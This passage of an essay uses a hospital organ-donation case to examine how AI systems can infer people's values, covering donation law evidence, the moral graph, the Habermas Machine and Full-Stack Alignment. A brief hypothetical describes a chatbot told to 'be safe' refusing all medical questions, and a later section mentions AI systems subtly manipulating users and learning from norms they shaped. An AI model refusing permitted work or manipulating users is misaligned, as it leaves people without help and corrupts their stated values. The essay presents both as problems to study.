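Brain measurements cannot help with Ruth now. The other sources point in different directions:

| Source | Evidence | What it would suggest about Ruth on its own |
|---|---|---|
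| Survey on donation in general | About 80% of the English public in favour | She probably wanted to donate |
| Survey on people's own organs | 56% prepared to donate | She may have wanted to |
| Register in an opt-in country | 12% consent in Germany | She almost certainly did not want to |
| Register in an opt-out country | 99.98% consent in Austria | She almost certainly did |
| English law | Silence counts as consent | She consented |
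| Families of people who recorded nothing | 45% support donation | She was slightly more likely not to want to |
| Families who know what their relative wanted | Almost 90% support donation | Her husband should follow her wishes, if he knows them |

The survey results come from *Evaluation of the Organ Donation (Deemed Consent) Act 2019 in England* (Mc Laughlin, Williams and colleagues, 2024). The figures on families cover the whole United Kingdom in 2025–26 and come from NHS Blood and Transplant (2026), which manages organ donation there. The German and Austrian rates come from a comparison that the behavioural scientists Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein published in 2003.

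### Discounting the distortions

Johnson and Goldstein counted everyone in an opt-out country as consenting unless they had objected, so Austria's 99.98 per cent consists mostly of people who never stated a choice. Germany and Austria are too similar for the gap between their consent rates to reflect what their people value. To isolate the effect of the default, the researchers asked 161 people online to imagine moving to a new state. Forty-two per cent agreed to be donors when the default was not to donate, compared with 82 per cent when the default was to donate and 79 per cent when there was no default. Changing one's answer took a single click, so effort explains little of the difference. Some people may have taken the default as a recommendation, and many probably had no settled preference. The result without a default suggests that opt-in registers understate willingness, though imagining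 a move to another state is very different from making a real decision about one's own death.

The surveys have a different problem. The 56 per cent who want to donate are a better guide than the 80 per cent who approve of donation, but even 56 per cent is too high for Ruth, because she recorded nothing and willing people are more likely to register. In a made-up population of 100 adults, 56 are willing, of whom 45 have registered, and another five people have opted out. Of the 50 who recorded nothing, only 11, or 22 per cent, are willing. The real figure may be higher, since some people who tell a survey that they would not donate are merely undecided.

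English law determines what a hospital may presume about Ruth, but it doesn't show what she thought. According to NHS Blood and Transplant's *Opt out legislation reports*, the presumption covers adults who live in the country where they die and had the capacity to understand it. It resembles the rule in Thea's country, where silence after a proper explanation counts as consent. Many English families use the word "consent" more as people in Vera's country do. Mc Laughlin and colleagues interviewed 103 relatives and friends about 83 potential donors and found that they did not regard deemed consent as a genuine choice, because the potential donor might never have made a decision.

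The law also conflicts with a working norm in hospitals. Under the Act, relatives are supposed to support the dead person's decision and no longer make it themselves, but most of those Mc Laughlin and colleagues interviewed still felt the decision was theirs. In practice it is theirs, because a family can override the presumption and even a registered wish (O'Neill, Thomas and colleagues, 2024, *Trends in organ donation in England, Scotland and Wales*). In 2025–26, 167 British families overruled a decision their relative had registered or expressed.

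Families' decisions are also an imperfect record of the dead person's values. Relatives often asked themselves whether the person would have wanted to go through surgery, rather than whether they would have wanted to save lives. In 41 of the 83 cases, the family agreed to the removal of some organs or tissues but not others, a distinction that a system recording only yes or no would lose.

### Whether changing the default raises donations

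The ministry needs to know whether an opt-out law would produce more donors. Johnson and Goldstein estimated that it would. After adjusting for differences such as education and religion, they found 16.4 deceased donors per million people in opt-out countries and 14.1 in opt-in countries. *Does changing defaults save lives* (2019), a later review, also found higher donation rates under opt-out laws, but concluded that the law was one factor among many.

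Comparisons like these cannot fully separate the effect of the law from other differences between countries. Spain and the United Kingdom both have opt-out laws, but Spain has almost twice as many donors per million people. Mc Laughlin and colleagues note that families are just as involved in Spain, but that Spanish hospitals have more intensive care beds and simpler forms.

More recent studies follow countries that changed their law. Max Planck Society's *Organ donation* reports on a study of Argentina, Chile, Sweden, Uruguay and Wales in which the switch to opt-out did not increase donations from people who had died. Güntürkün, Studte and colleagues (2025), in *Crowding-out effects of opt-out defaults*, compared six countries that switched between 2000 and 2023 with 18 that kept an opt-in law. The basic calculation is:

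effect of switching = change in countries that switched − change in countries that did not

If donors rose by 3 per million in the first group and by 2 in the second, the estimated effect would be 1. Güntürkün and colleagues found an average rise of 1.21 deceased donors per million, which was not statistically significant. Estimates for individual countries ranged from a fall of 3.25 in England to a rise of 5.22 in Argentina. The number of living donors, who mostly give a kidney, fell by 4.59 per million, or 29 per cent.

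The fall in living donors should be interpreted with some caution because England, Scotland and the Netherlands all switched to opt-out during the COVID pandemic, which disrupted transplants. The estimates for Argentina, Slovakia and Wales, which had switched years earlier, were also negative, but none was statistically significant on its own. Earlier research had found more living kidney transplants in opt-in countries, according to *Does opt-out legislation crowd out living organ donations?*, so the result is at least plausible.

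The pandemic also makes the British figures hard to interpret. O'Neill and colleagues found that consent in England fell from 68.3 per cent in spring 2019 to 63.2 per cent in spring 2023, but it also fell in Scotland and in Wales, which had changed its law in 2015. One study with nearly three years of follow-up concluded that the Welsh law had raised consent, while Mc Laughlin and colleagues found no evidence that the English law had. NHS Blood and Transplant's *International experts advise on action to support more families to say yes* (2026) reports that by January 2026 a British working group had concluded that legislation alone was not enough to raise consent rates.

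A system that judged the two laws by their donor registers would predict an enormous gain from switching to opt-out. The studies of countries that switched suggest that the ministry should expect little or no gain in deceased donors and should watch for a drop in living donors.

### Testing what Ruth valued

Suppose the hospital's system evaluates whether Ruth valued helping strangers enough to want to donate. She can no longer reflect on this, but her husband may know what she cared about. Spanish staff try to find out whether the person was generally willing to help others, while English nurses focus on the person's last known decision. When there is no known decision, the Spanish question is better because it concerns a lasting value from which a preference might follow.

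The British working group has moved in this direction. Its *Organ Donation Joint Working Group Draft Report* (Williment, Chambers and Forsythe, 2025) recommends that staff put the person's decision and values first and leave the law out of the conversation. This may well help a grieving family think about Ruth instead of the state. But a husband who later learned that the law had counted her silence as consent might feel that the hospital had kept something from him.

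The ministry should also consider whether people's willingness to donate depends on what they believe about others. In an experiment with 1,582 Germans, Güntürkün and colleagues found that people who read about organ shortages were more willing to donate an organ to a stranger during their lifetime than people who did not. So some reluctance to donate rests on a belief that others have already met the need. The ministry should tell survey respondents how many patients are waiting before asking what they would do.

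The harm falls on different people under each law. In the United Kingdom in 2025–26, 434 patients died while waiting for a transplant, and doctors removed another 899 from the list because their health had worsened. Under an opt-out law, the harm falls on people who objected but never said so, and on their families. Some groups may be overrepresented among these people. Mc Laughlin and colleagues found that people who had opted out in England were predominantly not white, and that in some minority families relatives share such decisions or leave them to a senior member. A law that assumes each person decides alone suits these families badly.

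The presumption of consent also predicts new cases poorly. If silence usually meant yes, families should support donation about as often for people who recorded nothing as for people who registered, but they support it about half as often. Families may refuse because they are unsure what their relative wanted, not because they know of an objection, but that uncertainty is a sign that they learned little from the silence.

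The evidence about Ruth's wishes does not justify a confident answer. The system should tell the nurse that Ruth recorded no decision and that the law permits donation, but it should not say that she agreed. It could suggest questions about what mattered to her. If her husband doesn't know, the record should show that her wishes were unknown.

Encouraging people to record a decision looks more promising for the ministry than relying on the default. The gain might be smaller than the 90 per cent figure implies, because people who register now may come from families that already favour donation. The ministry should also give people a way to say they are undecided. When the US state of Virginia asked people to choose, about 24 per cent of the first million said they were undecided.

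Families in the United Kingdom agreed to donation in 57 per cent of cases in 2025–26, down from 69 per cent five years earlier. This average combines families who knew what their relative wanted with those who had to guess, so it doesn't show how often either group agreed.

### The moral graph

Some researchers have tried to build the fourth and fifth steps into their data collection. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) defines a value by what a person pays attention to when making a choice and cares about for its own sake. Someone choosing a restaurant for a reunion with an old friend may check that it is open and that it is quiet enough for a real conversation. Only the second consideration expresses a value under this definition.

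They tested their method on a representative sample of 500 Americans. Each participant chose one of three difficult requests to a chatbot, such as a Christian girl's request for advice about an abortion. GPT-4 then interviewed the participant about what the chatbot should consider. If someone answered with a slogan, GPT-4 asked what they had paid attention to when making their own choices. It then listed these considerations on a "values card", which the participant could edit. Two people who both value honesty could get different cards if one attends to the strength of the evidence and the other to whether the listener might misunderstand.

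Participants then read stories, also written by GPT-4, about a person who moved from one card's value to another's, and said whether the person had become wiser. When most said yes, the researchers drew an arrow from the first card to the second. The finished "moral graph" had 85 values and 100 arrows, and each arrow applied to a particular context, such as advising someone in distress.

To find the wisest values, they used PageRank, a method developed for ranking web pages. In a simple version, each card passes its score along its arrows:

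score = 0.15 + 0.85 × (scores passed on by cards that lead to it)

Suppose participants judge card A wiser than B and C, and card D wiser than A. B and C score 0.15 each, A scores 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.30 = 0.405, and D scores 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.405 ≈ 0.49. D ranks first, although A won two comparisons and D won only one.

Klingefjord and colleagues see this as an advantage over voting, because it lets less common insights rise. On the abortion question, "Informed Autonomy" was the most common card among participants who had had or considered an abortion. It rose in the PageRank order as more people took part, but fell slightly in a count of direct votes. The researchers also rejected averaging, because it leaves out the circumstances in which each value applies and what some people have learned that others have not.

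The same feature makes the graph fragile. If one story persuades participants that D is wiser than A, D inherits all of A's support. GPT-4 wrote those stories to make each change look like a plausible gain in wisdom, and Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that its biases could affect the result. A good check would be to show other participants a story in which the same person moves from D to A.

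About 89 per cent of participants felt well represented by the process, and 89 per cent thought that their own value had ended up in a fair position, whether or not others had judged a different one wiser. This is good evidence that people accept the graph, but the study did not test whether they would accept the behaviour of a system trained on it.

The cards may also fail to preserve some values faithfully. Klingefjord and colleagues contrast a rule they invented as an example, "follow the word of the religious leader", with a participant's consideration of whether the chatbot could help the girl find people with more wisdom and experience. A believer who held to the rule might object that the card left out obedience, which was the whole point. But people whose first answers were ideological were as likely as others to say that the values they submitted and voted for expressed what they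 cared about.

The graph does not fully satisfy the fifth step. In about 4 per cent of cases, Klingefjord and colleagues found no value to reconcile a conflict, so they left that comparison out of the graph and let the AI system use its discretion. Someone reading the graph could not tell such a conflict from a question that nobody had considered. If participants were evenly split on whether Ruth's family should have the final say, the designer of a hospital system would need to see that disagreement.

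### Group statements written by AI

Later in 2024, Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a different way to combine people's views. Their system, the Habermas Machine, is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who wrote about how free discussion can lead to agreement. Members of a small group each write an opinion on a political question. A language model drafts several statements that the group might accept, and a second model predicts how each member would rank them. The system shows the group the statements that do best under a voting rule. Members criticise the winner, and the model revises it.

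More than 5,700 people took part in the experiments. They preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time, and their opinions tended to move closer together during the process. The successful statements gave weight to minority objections while respecting the majority. A virtual citizens' assembly in the United Kingdom produced similar results.

This method suits shared decisions, such as the ministry's, better than private ones. A group could discuss whether silence should count as consent, but a statement that everyone accepts would not reveal what Ruth wanted. Agreement on wording can also conceal a dispute. Supporters and opponents of an opt-out law could all accept that "donation is a generous gift and families deserve support", but their agreement would not help the ministry decide about the law. A designer who uses such statements should keep the original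 opinions and criticisms alongside them.

Both lines of work led to *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman and colleagues, December 2025). Its roughly 30 authors include all three creators of the moral graph, as well as Tessler and Bakker. *Full-Stack Alignment* nevertheless cites the 2024 work on group statements in its warning that methods based on free text often pick up political slogans instead of personal values.

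### Thick models of value

*Full-Stack Alignment* argues that aligning an AI system with its operator is not enough if the company or market around it pursues something else. A user's wish for meaningful connection may become "daily active users" for a platform and then quarterly revenue for investors. Edelman and colleagues want to preserve people's values through each of these translations, and they argue that neither preferences nor plain text can do this.

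Like Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, they object that a preference ranking leaves out people's reasons, and they extend the objection to public disputes. If one group ranks free speech above removing harmful posts and another does the reverse, a preference model treats the dispute as a difference in taste. It cannot represent the argument that free speech helps people find the truth, so under the model the groups have nothing to debate. It would also record the rejection of slavery only as a change in what people wanted, not as an improvement. Correcting preferences distorted by ignorance or addiction raises the same question as Railton's idealised adviser about which conditions count as good.

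Plain text can contain reasons, but nothing determines how a system should apply them. Suppose a developer tells a chatbot to "be helpful", and a student asks it for the answers to a take-home exam. The chatbot might give the answers, refuse so that the student learns, or explain the concepts without answering. If the developer adds "but be safe" after an accident, the chatbot may refuse all medical questions. The developer cannot easily predict how the two instructions will interact, or tell afterwards which one caused a mistake.

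Edelman and colleagues propose "thick models of value", which restrict what a system may count as a value. They describe four kinds of restriction, which designers can combine:

- A value must have a certain subject or form. The moral graph, for instance, excludes considerations that are only a means to something else.
- It must have a connection with real practice. A rule counts as a community's norm only if the community accepts it or uses it to cooperate.
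- It must pass a basic test of fitness, such as remaining good from several people's points of view.
- It must improve on another value, for example by correcting an omission or by explaining when honesty should give way to tact.

The proposal combines individual and social evidence more explicitly than preferences or text do. Its restriction on form can draw on one person's choices, while its test of practice requires evidence about a community. It also gives a designer a reason to separate Ruth's generosity from the fact that she never filled in a form.

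Edelman and colleagues compare the restrictions to a grammar, which limits how people can express themselves without deciding what they say. But the restrictions are less neutral than this suggests, because someone has to judge which considerations are only means and whether a new value improves on an old one. If a devout family refuses donation because the body must stay whole, its reason might fail the test of being good from several points of view, although many people would regard the refusal as expressing a value. Still, a clear merit of the restrictions is that people can inspect and dispute them, whereas in a model trained on ratings the equivalent judgements are hidden among thousands of comparisons.

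For now, a designer can use the paper's criticisms with more confidence than its proposed remedy. The paper's own table of problems describes thick models as "Still mostly theoretical", with few existing implementations. The paper also lists as open questions whether the moral graph would work for larger and more diverse populations, and whether values collected this way can reliably guide an AI system.

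### When an AI system changes the norms it learns from

All these methods assume that people's values exist before the system acts. But a widely used system can change what people do and expect, and its developer may later collect the results as new evidence of what they value. Edelman and colleagues warn that after a long conversation it becomes hard to distinguish what a user wanted from a suggestion they merely accepted. Either good help or subtle manipulation can leave a user satisfied.

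A small example shows how this could mislead a developer. Suppose that an app helps people decide whether to register as organ donors, and recommends whatever most users chose in the previous year. One user in five follows the recommendation regardless, and the others decide for themselves. If *p* is the share who would register without advice, and the app recommends registering, then:

recorded share = 0.8*p* + 0.2

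When *p* is 55 per cent, the app records 64 per cent. If *p* falls to 45 per cent, the app still records 56 per cent, so it keeps recommending registration even though most people would rather not register. The recorded share drops below half only when *p* falls below 37.5 per cent. Retraining the app every month would not help, because the new data would contain the same error.

Organ donation laws provide evidence of a similar effect, though from governments rather than AI. In the German experiment, people who imagined an opt-out law with 99 per cent of the population registered felt a stronger obligation to donate after death than people who imagined an opt-in law with 40 per cent registered. They were also more likely to think that there were enough organs. Across three of their studies, Güntürkün and colleagues found that this belief helped to explain why people under opt-out were less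 willing to give an organ to a friend or stranger while alive. An AI system that detected a fall in living donations after a change in the law might infer that people had become less generous, when many of them had concluded that their organs weren't needed.

In a further experiment, 1,225 people in Switzerland, which plans to adopt an opt-out law, imagined that it was already in force. Those who read a realistic account of what such laws achieve were less likely to believe that supply would be sufficient than those who read the standard description or an optimistic one. Telling people how little a system or a law has solved may therefore reduce its side effects.

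The Habermas Machine raises a related difficulty, because its participants' opinions converged while it was mediating. They may have learned from each other, or the AI's wording may have led them towards a position that none of them would have reached alone. If a developer trained the next version on their final opinions, that version would learn partly from the previous one. Klingefjord and colleagues hope that a far more capable AI could one day add values to the moral graph for people to check. That check would be weaker if those people had already learned their idea of wisdom from the same AI.

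As a precaution, the donation app could ask users what they think before giving any advice, and keep both answers. It could also give no recommendation to a randomly chosen tenth of users. When opinion turned, 45 per cent of this group would register, and the developer would see that the recommendation no longer matched what most people wanted. But if the app became popular enough, even these users would have friends who had followed its advice, leaving no group free of its influence.
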